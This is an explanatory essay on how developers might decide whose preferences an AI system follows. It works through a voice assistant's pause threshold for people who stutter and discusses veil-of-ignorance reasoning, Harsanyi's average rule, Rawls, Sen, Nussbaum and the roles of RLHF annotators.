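# Choosing whose preferences an AI system should follow when you do not know your own position

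## The problem and a worked case

People who use the same AI system often want different things from it. Some want short answers and others want long ones. Some want a warning before any medical advice, which others find patronising. Whoever decides how the system behaves (a company, a team of engineers, a regulator) favours some people's preferences over others', even if unintentionally. These choosers also have a position of their own, meaning the circumstances that determine how a given behaviour affects a person, such as health, income, abilities and role. Their position can bias their choice, and it can change.

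Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks which principles developers should build into AI, who has the right to decide, and whether anyone can do so without simply imposing their views on other people. He argues that letting the system learn from what people do leaves open whose behaviour the data should include and who should decide that. He adds that people can be mistaken in what they do and believe, so no amount of data about how they behave settles what a system ought to do.

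### A pause that suits some speakers

Voice assistants are a small, measurable case of the conflict. An assistant such as Siri or Alexa uses a component called the endpointer to tell when a speaker has finished. For each short stretch of audio, the endpointer estimates how likely it is that the request is complete, using cues such as the length of the silence so far and the chance that the latest word is the last one. Once the estimate passes a threshold, the assistant stops recording and acts. A high threshold makes everyone wait, while a low one cuts off people who pause in mid-sentence. People who stutter often pause this way, because one form of stuttering is the block, a stop in the flow of speech that can be completely silent.

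Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, measured the trade-off at Apple. They took an endpointer whose threshold cut off only 3% of requests from the general population and ran it on 5,370 recordings from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. It cut off 23.8% of the recordings overall, and more than half of the recordings from 7 of the people. The researchers then used recordings from 50 other people who stutter to set three higher thresholds, one for each grade of severity, and tested those on the same 41 people.

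| Speech used to set the threshold | Requests cut off | Median delay after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s |

The participants recorded themselves alone, and the researchers ran the endpointer on the recordings afterwards. No participant experienced the longer delay, so the figures measure how long the wait is but not how much people mind it. Lea and colleagues expect users to differ, since one who often blocks may gladly accept a slower assistant, while one who rarely does may find it annoying. The most common gap between two people's turns in conversation is 0 to 0.2 seconds, according to research across ten languages cited in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta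 and colleagues, 2026). A two-second delay is ten times the top of that range.

The chooser's own position matters here because a fluent engineer who tests an assistant at her desk notices every extra half-second of waiting but is never cut off. Lea and colleagues write that developers train endpointers largely on speech from people who do not stutter, and tune them to respond as fast as possible. Other people's products then inherit the result through defaults. Popoca Moran and colleagues compared the default settings of two open-source frameworks for building voice agents, Pipecat and LiveKit. The minimum silence in the voice detector was 0.2 seconds in Pipecat and 0.55 seconds in LiveKit. Both frameworks also use a separate model to detect the end of a turn, so silence is only part of the decision, but developers who keep the defaults still use a minimum silence that someone else chose.

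Position can also affect the data. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers treat non-disabled people as the default source of knowledge, including about disability. In one example, annotators who stutter disagreed with the existing labels on more than 25% of the clips they reviewed from a widely cited dataset of stuttered speech. Annotators who do not stutter tended to go by what they could hear, while those who do also drew on breathing, tone and pace. Even professionals differ when they label stuttering, so the disagreement does not prove the original labels wrong, but it is a reason to doubt that a well-meaning chooser with a large dataset already knows what a given silence means.

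### Basic terms

A stakeholder is anyone affected by the AI system's behaviour, whether or not they use it. For example, a colleague who overhears someone repeat the same command four times to a voice assistant is a stakeholder in that assistant. An atypical user is someone whose needs differ from most users' in a way that changes how the system's behaviour affects them. The term describes a person's relation to a particular design and is not a judgement of the person, so someone who stutters may be an atypical user of a voice assistant but a typical user of a keyboard.

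A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another. Gabriel distinguishes between the preferences people reveal through their behaviour, the preferences they would hold under ideal conditions, and their interests. These can differ widely. For example, if someone gave up on voice assistants years ago, her behaviour reveals nothing about the pause she would like, though she may have a firm view about it.

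Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, judged by that person's own preferences unless stated otherwise. Unlike a ranking, which gives only the order of outcomes, utilities also show how much better one outcome is than another. Adding up different people's utilities also requires assuming that ten points for one person matter as much as ten points for another. This is a substantial assumption, and we have no way to test it directly.

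An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Examples include majority voting and the average rule, which chooses the behaviour with the highest mean utility across stakeholders. Two rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, so the choice of rule itself favours some people.

Preference training adjusts a model using people's comparisons of its outputs. In the usual form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the better of two answers to the same request. Developers fit a scoring model that predicts those judgements, then train the AI system to give answers that score highly. Because it combines many people's judgements into a single system, preference training acts as an aggregation rule that weighs their preferences in a particular way, even if its designers never thought of it as one.

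### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Not knowing your own position" can describe three quite different situations, and arguments go wrong when people mix them up.

Behind a veil of ignorance, people choose as if they did not know which position they will occupy. The philosopher John Rawls gave the idea that name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The economist John Harsanyi had used the same idea earlier, and the two disagreed about which rule people would choose behind the veil. The engineer knows that she speaks fluently, but she deliberately sets that fact aside and asks which pause she would pick if she might turn out to be any of the assistant's users. She then cannot tilt the choice towards fluent speakers for her own benefit. More research would not lift the veil, because the ignorance is a condition of the exercise.

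She is also truly uncertain about her own future. Tang and colleagues point out that ageing, illness and injury can disable anyone at any time, and they cite the World Health Organization's figure of about 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, with a significant disability. Several conditions that begin in adulthood affect pauses in speech. Lea and colleagues mention Parkinson's disease, which can cause unpredictable silences, and expressive aphasia, a language difficulty that often follows a stroke and makes it take longer to find a word. So a fluent engineer has a selfish reason to want an assistant that waits. The strength of that reason depends on her age and health, and her odds of needing a longer pause are not the same as the odds that a randomly chosen user needs one. The argument also gives her little reason to care about needs that almost always begin in childhood.

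A designer's uncertainty is about other people: which users the system will meet and how they will speak. Research can reduce it, but usage records, the obvious source of data, are a poor one. Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, surveyed 40 people who stutter and found that about 42% used no voice-based AI tools at all. A recurring complaint was that assistants stop listening during blocks, repetitions and long pauses. Lea and colleagues' survey of 61 people who stutter in the United States found higher use, with 59 having tried a voice assistant and about half using one at least weekly. But 36 of the 59 gave being cut off as a reason for not using assistants more. Both samples were small and made up of volunteers, and the questions differed, so neither survey gives a reliable rate for people who stutter in general. Both do suggest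 that the people an assistant serves worst are likely to be scarce in its usage records.

Even a complete list of users would not show how each person will speak on a given day or in a given situation. Forty of the 61 people in Lea and colleagues' survey said that their speech changes from day to day. Most of the people who stutter in Toyin and colleagues' survey reported sharp rises in severity in formal or high-pressure situations, or with particular listeners. The assistant itself may also affect how a person speaks. One respondent to Lea and colleagues' survey said of a smart speaker that takes any hesitation for the end of a request, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse."

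Distinguishing the three shows which replies answer which arguments. "I am very unlikely ever to need a longer pause" fairly answers an appeal to the engineer's own future, but it doesn't answer the veil argument, because behind the veil she must ignore that fact. "We have no data on users who stutter" describes a designer's uncertainty, which doesn't make the designer impartial, since someone who knows nothing about other people's needs can still build for her own.

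### The voice assistant

Suppose a company must decide how long its voice assistant should wait after a speaker pauses before treating them as finished. Among its users, 90% speak fluently. The other 10% stutter or use a speech device, such as one that reads typed phrases aloud with gaps between them. The company is considering three settings, Short, Medium and Long. All the numbers below are invented.

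| Setting | Utility, fluent users (90%) | Utility, other users (10%) | Average with the 10% left out | Average with everyone counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short wait | 80 | 10 | **80** | 73 |
| Medium wait | 76 | 60 | 76 | **74.4** |
| Long wait | 65 | 70 | 65 | 65.5 |

Fluent users like a quick reply, but they lose only 4 points in going from Short to Medium. The other users gain 50, because with Short the assistant keeps interrupting them. Long helps those users a little more than Medium but irritates the fluent users.

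If the company leaves out the 10%, perhaps because it tested the assistant only on its own fluent staff, the average rule picks Short. If it counts them, each average is 0.9 times the fluent users' utility plus 0.1 times the other users' utility. Short comes to 72 + 1 = 73, Medium to 68.4 + 6 = 74.4, and Long to 58.5 + 7 = 65.5, so Medium wins, although the rule and the fluent users' preferences are the same. Medium leads by only 1.4 points, and Short could win if the second group were smaller or the penalty for cut-offs were milder. Lea and colleagues estimate that stuttering alone affects roughly 1% of people, so the 10% is a convenient round figure for a broader group, not a statistic.

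The case is simpler than real life in other ways too. Everyone within a group has the same utilities, and each person stays in one group, although real speakers vary from day to day. The company in the case can also offer only one setting, whereas Apple already lets Watch owners choose Default, Longer or Longest for how long Siri waits. Someone at Apple still has to decide how long Default is, and a user who needs Longest has to find it in the accessibility settings.

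Some newer systems have no fixed pause to set. GPT-Live, an OpenAI speech model that takes in audio while it produces its own, decides many times a second whether to speak or keep listening, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. Popoca Moran and colleagues list its turn detection as internal and not configurable. The model still has to trade off interrupting against delaying, but an outsider can't read that trade-off as a number of seconds. OpenAI reports that participants strongly preferred GPT-Live to its older voice mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, on measures that included turn-taking and interruptions. That result depends on who took part. If nearly all of them spoke fluently, a large majority could prefer the new model even if it served everybody else poorly.

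The company has to take the same steps whatever the technology. It has to decide whose preferences count, and what the people choosing may know about themselves and the users. It has to adopt a rule for choosing with that limited knowledge, and find out what people in unusual positions want. Then it has to combine the answers into one behaviour, or decide that the system should behave differently for different users.

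## Deciding who counts and what the choosers may not know

The company in the worked case must list the people who count before it can use a veil of ignorance, because those are the people a chooser behind the veil might turn out to be. Suppose the engineer asks which pause she would want if she might be any of the company's paying subscribers. A child who talks to the family's speaker is not a subscriber, so even if the engineer is perfectly impartial among subscribers, she has no chance of turning out to be that child and no reason to consider what the child needs.

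### Paying users, all users and everyone affected

The shortest list of people whose preferences could count contains only paying customers. They fund the product, the company has made promises to them, and they can take their money elsewhere. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of its effects on other people. It is socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. By these definitions, an assistant that pleases paying customers would be directly aligned if the company wants it to please them.

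In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. The model does what he wants, so this is a failure of social alignment. The polarisation is an externality, an effect on people who did not agree to it and are not compensated for it.

Counting only the people who pay creates a further problem, because who pays depends on how well the product already works for them. Suppose the company sells a paid plan. People who stutter or use a speech device are 10% of its users but only 4% of its subscribers, because many are tired of being interrupted. Among subscribers, Short averages 77.2 and Medium 75.4, so the average rule picks Short. With the utilities in the worked case, Medium beats Short only when the group makes up more than about 7.4% of the people counted. An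 early decision to use Short can therefore drive away the people whose presence would have justified Medium, and later surveys of subscribers will seem to confirm that Short was right.

The case for counting all users, not only those who pay, is that an interruption is just as annoying on a free plan. Counting all users still leaves out people who have given up on using the system, and many of the people who stutter in Toyin and colleagues' survey were non-users.

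The widest group usually considered is everyone an AI system will affect. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from this group, which they call the "stakeholder population" and whose preferences would ideally count when developers align the system. They recognise that nobody can ask all of these people, so a smaller group has to stand in for them, either a representative sample or delegates whom the stakeholders elect. The stakeholder population still matters because it determines whom the smaller group should represent. Even a perfect sample of subscribers, for example, would poorly represent everyone the system affects.

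Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses a self-driving car to show how much can depend on whose preferences count. Its passengers usually want to arrive sooner, while almost everyone else would be better off if the car used less energy. One study he cites found that a self-driving car's energy use per mile varies by 13% depending on its programming, which adds up to a great deal across a worldwide fleet. If passengers choose the driving style, people outside the car have no say. Some passengers will never choose, so the car also needs a default, and if it learns that default from other passengers' choices, people outside the car still have no say.

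The case for the widest list seems strong, but Korinek and Balwit point out that larger groups generally agree on less than smaller ones. They don't expect society to have a complete ranking of everything an AI system might do, so they ask only that the system respect the part of the ranking on which people agree. For example, people might agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C.

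This approach settles nothing in the worked case because the two groups disagree about every pair of options. Fluent users rank Short above Medium and Medium above Long, and the other users rank them the opposite way. Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement could settle more questions than unanimity. They give no figure, but if 90% were enough, the company would have to adopt the fluent users' entire ranking and choose Short, even though Short is much worse for the others. This standard is risky for atypical users because they are often the few who disagree. The approach does offer them some protection, because Korinek and Balwit think society already agrees that nobody should actively discriminate against minorities. They describe rights as a common way to write down such partial agreement. A company could reasonably ask whether an assistant that cuts off a quarter of some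 people's requests breaks the norm against discrimination.

### People who need a representative

Some of those affected cannot tell the company what they want. Conitzer and colleagues mention small children and non-human animals, who might need others to represent them. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, adds future generations, who will live with today's decisions but cannot take part in them.

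The case for including these groups is that they are just as affected even if they can't state a preference. How much they lose by being left out depends on who else is included. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, but he thinks leaving children out may not matter very much if their parents have a say, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. He worries more about future generations, because people tend to give less weight to the more distant future.

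Companies can easily assume by mistake that disabled people need a representative to answer for them. A man who types phrases into a speech device can say exactly how long he wants an assistant to wait, if the survey doesn't time out while he types. He needs a survey that gives him enough time, and a representative would only replace his answer with a guess. Other people do need help. White, in *Fairness of AI for People with Disabilities*, points out that some people cannot give informed consent to data collection, perhaps because of their disability, or would find the choice very hard to understand. So it makes sense to change how the questions are asked first, and to appoint representatives only for people who still cannot answer.

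If a person has never formed a preference about an assistant, their representative has none to report and can only judge what would be good for them. The company is then measuring interests rather than preferences, in Gabriel's terms. The representative also has a position of their own. A fluent parent may find a slow assistant in the kitchen as irritating as the engineer does, and may honestly believe that the child would prefer a faster one.

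Tests of competence carry a similar risk. Baum considers whether to exclude people whom society regards as dangerously antisocial, who might, for instance, teach cars to drive recklessly. He points out that somebody would have to define the group, and that ideas about madness and mental illness have changed dramatically over time. A designer who defines the group now may therefore be repeating a current prejudice.

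### Voting on who may vote

Even if people vote on who should be on the list, somebody must first choose the voters. If an earlier vote chose them, somebody had to choose the voters for that one. Political theorists call this the boundary problem, and Arrhenius notes that they wrote very little about it until the 1980s.

People who already have a vote have a reason to keep others out because, as Goodin observes in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, each new voter dilutes the power of the existing ones. Before Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* hoped that middle-class men, once they had the vote, would help working people win it too, but they did not. Existing voters can be generous. In Baum's example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them, though the women had to wait until men did so.

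The fluent users in the worked case are in the same situation as the men. If the company asks its subscribers whether to count people who have given up on the assistant, 96% of those voting speak fluently, and each of them would lose 4 points if the larger list leads to Medium. Many might accept such a small loss, but the people with the most at stake have no vote.

Baum argues that developers cannot avoid deciding who counts by leaving the decision to the AI. A system that learns its values from the people around it must start with a rule about whom to learn from, and its designers supply that rule, even if they don't realize it.

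A popular alternative to voting on who counts is the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in it. This avoids the regress, but it is circular, because who is affected can depend on what is decided. For example, a woman may have stopped using voice assistants years ago. If the company keeps Short, she seems unaffected, since she doesn't use the product. If it chooses Medium, she might come back and benefit a good deal. Counting only the people affected by the final choice would therefore leave her out if the company made the bad choice of keeping Short.

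The company can deal with this by counting everyone whom any available setting would affect. That puts her on the list before anyone has chosen a setting, but it also makes the list very long. For a system with users all over the world, it might include almost everybody. The company still uses some of its own judgement, because it decides which settings are available. It can at least publish the list and its reasons, so that people who were left out can challenge them.

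### What raters are for

Developers choose who counts whenever they hire people, known as annotators, to compare a model's outputs for preference training. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers seldom say what annotators are there to do, and he describes three possible roles. Annotators may extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they may have authority, which means that their decisions give the developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree.

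Each role calls for different people. The last column of the table applies Coyne's account to an annotator who stutters and disagrees with most other annotators about whether an assistant answered too early.

| Role | Whom to recruit | What the disagreement amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | An error, if the designers side with the majority |
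| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, including first-hand experience | Possibly something that the others missed |
| Give evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or people who are good at judging what others think | Part of the result |
| Hold authority | A random, representative group | A vote |

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project is Coyne's clearest example of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they treated less than 75% agreement with them as a reason to reject an annotator, though not an absolute one. This makes sense if the aim is to copy the researchers' judgement. But if the researchers all speak fluently and the task is to judge pauses, the same filter would tend to remove the people who know most about blocks.

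In a project from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter them by agreement. They hoped to benefit from varied data and the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne reads this as an example of the evidence role.

Evidence about facts and evidence about preferences can require different groups. Coyne distinguishes a representative group, which roughly matches the population, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of relevant differences. The company needs a representative group to find out how many people would accept a two-second wait. It needs a diverse group to find out all the ways an assistant can fail people, because people in a given situation are often the only ones who can foresee how a decision will harm them. The annotators who stutter in Tang and colleagues' example had this kind of first-hand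 knowledge. A group of fifty annotators with fifty different speech patterns would be very good at finding faults, even though it would be a terrible sample of public opinion.

Authority is the most demanding role for annotators. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority over a company. A group might have some, but only if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the company agrees to be bound by it. The company cannot then remove members for disagreeing with the designers or overrule the group when it dislikes the result, because the group's authority comes from its members' independence.

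Random selection can leave out small groups, however. If 1% of people stutter, a random panel of 50 has about a 60% chance of including nobody who does. Coyne mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even when they are too few to ordinarily get a representative. A company that reserves places for them makes the panel less proportional to ensure they are heard.

Coyne chooses between the roles based on the kind of question the annotators have to answer. Factual questions call for evidence from people who know, and questions about community standards, such as whether a phrase is offensive, call for evidence about what the community thinks. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and no independent standard can settle the matter, he allows either extension or authority. He also gives some weight to the company's property rights and reputation, particularly in matters of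 style. He thinks the company has no moral need to consult the public about whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral.

The length of the pause can decide whether some people are able to use the product at all. When it does, a company could defend Short much less convincingly as a matter of style, part of the product's brisk character. Coyne recommends breaking a task into parts and giving each part its own pipeline, which suits the pause well. Whether a speaker had finished is a factual question, and people who stutter have special knowledge of it. How much people mind waiting is a question about preferences. The company itself or a panel with authority should decide how to weigh one group's irritation against another's exclusion.

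Mixing the roles can also hide who is responsible. Coyne warns that a company may tell the public that its annotators are independent experts or representatives while still selecting and correcting them according to its own views. The company then appears to share responsibility for any harm, although it has kept nearly all of the control.

### What to hide from the choosers

Once the company has a list, it must decide what the choosers may know. At a minimum, they must not know which person on the list they are. Rawls withholds much more. Westerstrand (2024) explains in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* that the parties behind his veil don't know their place in society, their personal attributes, or their conception of the good, which is their view of what makes a life worthwhile.

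Gabriel applies this thicker veil to AI. He asks which principles people would choose to regulate AI if they did not know who they were or what they believed, and so could not favour their own views. He takes this approach because people hold different and reasonable moral views, so building even a true moral theory into AI would impose it on those who reject it.

He expects the answer to vary with the technology, since people would want different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system that helps to run schools or hospitals. But he thinks some principles would probably recur. The choosers would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would value opportunities for human control and oppose large gaps between the people who gain from AI and those who lose. In its strong form, this last idea would require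 AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. Applied worldwide, it would mean that no AI system counts as aligned until it benefits the world's worst-off people.

Westerstrand instead starts from the principles that Rawls thought people would choose, and applies them directly to organisations that develop or deploy AI. Her first guideline is that an AI system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties. This is more definite than Gabriel's proposal, but it depends on Rawls's principles applying to private companies. Rawls wrote them for the basic structure of society, and philosophers disagree about whether companies are part of it. Some include only institutions with legal power to coerce, while others include any institution that profoundly affects people's lives. Westerstrand includes AI companies, partly because of their profound effects. By starting from Rawls's principles,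 she also inherits his assumptions about who would be choosing them.

Hiding the choosers' values as well as their positions can change what they decide. Suppose the engineer thinks speed is the whole point of a voice assistant. If only her position is hidden, she may imagine having a stutter while still valuing speed as she does now, and decide she would put up with being interrupted. If her values are hidden too, she has to consider what someone with a stutter would care about. This matters more where people disagree about values themselves, for example about whether an assistant should give medical advice without a warning.

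A serious objection to hiding values is that doing so treats people's moral convictions as a source of bias, like their income, although they may hold them for good reasons. A doctor who believes that patients have a right to blunt answers will not be persuaded by hearing that she would have agreed to warnings if she had forgotten her beliefs. Gabriel seems aware of the limits of such hypothetical agreement. He describes voting as a way for people to actually endorse principles, which can make those principles binding in a way they would not otherwise be. In Coyne's terms, an engineer who chooses behind a veil may be fair, but nobody has given her the authority to choose.

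The choosers also may or may not know how large each group is. They can't tell from group sizes which person they are, so impartiality alone doesn't require hiding the sizes. But choosers who know the sizes can sacrifice a minority because it is small. Rawls in effect hides the sizes, since his parties have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any given position.

In the worked case, Medium wins under the average rule when the shares are known. If the engineer doesn't know them, she might treat the two groups as equally likely. Short then averages 45, Medium 68 and Long 67.5, so Medium still wins, but Long is now a close second and Short is far behind. Suppose a colleague then points out that people who stutter and people who use speech devices are really two groups. The users and their utilities are the same as before, but with three equally likely groups, Short averages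 33.3, Medium 65.3 and Long 68.3, so Long wins.

Hiding the group sizes mostly shifts their influence to whoever divides people into groups. The engineer could use a rule that ignores probabilities, such as the worst-off rule, or she could let the choosers see the sizes and protect small groups in some other way. Either way, deciding what to hide already favours some rules over others.

### Disability and Rawls's contract

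Rawls's veil does not protect disabled people in quite the way one might expect. A veil that hid everything about a person would protect disabled people better than almost anyone else, because whoever chooses the rules might turn out to be disabled.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls assumes that all citizens are fully cooperating members of society over a complete life. He sets aside disabilities so severe that they prevent this. A disability that prevented someone from ever working or taking part in politics might be severe enough, but a stutter would not. Rawls wants to find principles for the simpler case first and then see whether they can be extended. He does not deny that people with such severe disabilities have claims on others.

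Because the parties don't know what they value, Rawls has them compare people's positions by their shares of primary goods, which are things that people are likely to want whatever else they want. These include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. One of his principles allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged most, and he identifies the least advantaged by their share of these goods.

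In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) tested several theories of equality on disability and found that both utilitarianism and Rawls's theory failed. Utilitarians aim for the greatest total utility, so they would give each unit of income to whoever gains most from it. Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. A utilitarian would give the disabled person less income, adding to the disadvantage they already have from getting less utility out of the same income.

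For example, suppose two people share 100 units of income, and each person's utility is the square root of their income, halved for the disabled person. An equal split gives the non-disabled person a utility of 7.1 and the disabled person 3.5, for a total of 10.6. The total is highest, at 11.2, when the non-disabled person gets 80 units and the disabled person gets 20, which gives them utilities of 8.9 and 2.2. Equalizing their utilities requires reversing the shares, so that the disabled person gets 80 units, and this lowers the total to 8.9.

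With the pause, by contrast, counting the smaller group moved the average rule towards what that group needed, because those users gained far more from Medium than anyone else lost. Sen's problem would arise if the company were dividing up engineering time and found that an hour spent on severely impaired speech improved recognition less than an hour spent on fluent speech. An average can therefore help atypical users in one decision and neglect them in another.

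Sen also finds equal utility inadequate. A disabled person may be cheerful by temperament or have learned to expect little, and so may have no less utility than others. Under a theory based only on utility, that person would get no help, even if they could not leave the house.

Sen objects that Rawls's index of primary goods gives a disabled person nothing extra for the disability. Two people with the same rights and income are equally well off by this index, even if one has to spend much of that income on getting around. Rawls had worried that hard cases might distract our moral judgement by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replies that leaving these cases out for fear of a mistake can guarantee the opposite mistake. He also thinks the problem extends beyond a few exceptional people, since needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and even body size. He proposes looking instead at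 what he calls basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, feed oneself and take part in the life of the community.

A company could make the same mistake with its assistant. Under Short, everyone can buy the same device with the same features at the same price, so a list of what each customer has would show perfect equality, even though one group gets 80 points from the device and the other gets 10.

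Sen's objection that primary goods are only means to freedom may not apply to all of them. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in *Freer than Others*, a London Review of Books review of a later book by Sen, that freedom is itself one of Rawls's primary goods. Williams thought the fault might lie in how Rawls had described primary goods. His point about freedom helps Rawls answer the objection for liberties, but the objection still applies to income and wealth.

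Martha Nussbaum (2003), in *Beyond the Social Contract*, thinks the problem lies in social contract theory itself, not only in the index. Social contract theories imagine people who are roughly equal in power and ability and who agree to cooperate because each will benefit. Someone who needs a great deal of care and produces little has nothing to offer in such a bargain. So although Rawls's veil hides the parties' class and talents from them, they still know that their abilities fall within the normal range and that they are not severely disabled.

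Nussbaum traces this to confusing the question of who designs the principles with the question of whom they are for. Contract theories give the same answer to both, so anyone who cannot take part in the bargaining is also left out of the group the principles are meant to serve. She also doubts that "normal" is a neutral standard, because how productive a person can be depends on surroundings that other people have built to suit themselves. Her alternative starts from a list of capabilities that she thinks human dignity requires, and guarantees everyone a minimum of each. It assumes that people cooperate for many reasons, including a love of justice, and not only for their own benefit.

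White applies Nussbaum's argument to AI. He repeats her point that making buildings accessible is a different task from correcting income inequality, and that plenty of one capability cannot make up for the lack of another. On this view, a discount for customers who stutter would not make up for an assistant that keeps interrupting them.

Rawls had replies to some of this, including one in an essay for Sen and Williams's 1982 collection *Utilitarianism and beyond*. His theory works in stages, and the choosers learn more at each stage. At the legislative stage they know the general facts about their society, including how common various illnesses and accidents are and what it costs to treat them. Rawls suggests that they could then decide how much to spend on citizens' ordinary medical needs, and perhaps extend the solution to harder cases. He acknowledges that the idea of primary goods may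 have to be given up if no solution can be found even for ordinary medical needs.

Leaving disability to the legislative stage has some merit, because nobody can plan sensibly for a condition without knowing how many people have it and what helps them. But by then the choosers have already settled the basic principles without disabled people in mind. Rawls also describes the aim of health care as restoring people so that they can cooperate fully again, which suits a broken leg much better than a lifelong disability.

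Software companies often work in the same order. They tune a product for typical users and add accessibility settings later, such as Apple's option to make Siri wait longer for a user to finish speaking. This does little harm if the later change is easy, as when the length of the pause is a single number. It is a bigger problem when the model controls when to speak and there is no setting to change.

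Another reply is to change the list of primary goods or how it applies. The philosopher Norman Daniels extended Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity to health care, because illness and disability reduce a person's range of opportunities. Another philosopher, Eva Kittay, proposed adding care itself to the list, since everyone depends on it at some time. Changes like these answer much of Sen's objection, but Nussbaum argues that they make it harder to tell who the least advantaged are. Rawls can identify them fairly easily as long as he measures advantage mainly by income and wealth. Once mobility, health and care count as well, somebody has to decide how much mobility is worth how much income.

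Some defenders of the social contract change the bargain instead. In *Disability and the Social Contract*, Silvers and Stein (2007) note that a fair return for a benefit need not match it in kind or amount, and that most accommodations for disabled people seem to cost very little. If so, fewer people are poor partners in cooperation than the theory supposes. In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Leslie Pickering Francis replace bargaining with trust as the basis of the contract. People who could never negotiate terms can still trust others and be trusted, and trustees can act for those who need them.

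A company choosing how an AI system should behave can meet Nussbaum's objection more easily than Rawls can. Nussbaum objects to a bargain between equals for mutual advantage, and the engineer isn't bargaining with anyone. She uses the veil only to make her own choice impartial, so she can decide that she might turn out to be any stakeholder, including one with a severe disability. Sen's objection still applies, because the engineer has to judge each setting by what people can do with it, not by what they have been sold. She also has to know what those people's lives are like. The veil requires her to imagine being a woman whose speech stops for three seconds mid-sentence, but she can't learn from it what that woman would want.

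## Choosing a rule without knowing your position

The engineer now has a list of people she might turn out to be and has agreed to ignore which of them she is, but she still can't choose a pause. Being impartial doesn't determine how much risk to take, so a risk-taker and a cautious person behind the same veil could look at the same table of utilities and ask for different settings. Harsanyi and Rawls both believed that careful reasoning could determine how much risk to take, but Harsanyi arrived at the average rule and Rawls at the worst-off rule.

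### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, imagines a man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he is a millionaire under capitalism and would be a badly paid official under socialism. The preference may be reasonable, but it is not a moral judgement. Harsanyi argues that it would be one if the man chose between the two systems as though he had an equal chance of occupying every position in either. The average rule then follows from a few premises. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) states these premises separately, so that a critic can say which one she rejects.

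The observer, and everyone she might become, must choose between gambles consistently, as expected utility theory requires. One of the theory's axioms is independence. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who satisfies such axioms chooses as if she were maximising her expected utility, the average of her utilities weighted by each outcome's probability.

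Utilities of this kind come from choices between gambles. Suppose we assign a woman who stutters a utility of 10 for Short and 70 for Long. These numbers are arbitrary, like those assigned to the freezing and boiling points on a temperature scale. If she would be equally happy with Medium for certain or a gamble with a 5/6 chance of Long and a 1/6 chance of Short, then both have the same utility. The gamble is worth 5/6 × 70 + 1/6 × 10 = 60, so Medium is also worth 60 to her.

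When the observer imagines being someone else, she must also take on that person's tastes. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives the example of a policy of serving a lot of fish in a student dormitory. Whether the policy is fair depends on whether the students like fish, not on whether the observer does. The economist William Vickrey had described a similar observer in 1945, but Mongin points out that Vickrey's observer forgets only her income and keeps her own tastes. Harsanyi's observer has to compare, for example, being a fluent user who has a Long wait with being a man who types his sentences and has a Medium wait, taking on each person's tastes. Economists call such a comparison an extended preference.

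Harsanyi also assumes an equal chance. If there are n people, the observer supposes that she has a 1/n chance of being each of them, so she values a setting x at

W(x) = (1/n) × [U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + Uₙ(x)],

which is the average utility. Her chances are equal for each person, not for each group, so in the worked case she has a 90% chance of being a fluent user, and Medium wins.

### The aggregation theorem

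Harsanyi had already found another route to a sum of utilities in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). This one has no veil, and nobody imagines being anyone else. Each person has consistent preferences between gambles, and so does whoever makes the moral judgement. If at least one person prefers option A to option B and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally better. From these assumptions alone, the moral ranking must follow a weighted sum:

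W(x) = a₁U₁(x) + a₂U₂(x) + … + aₙUₙ(x).

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later writers have proved the result in several other ways.

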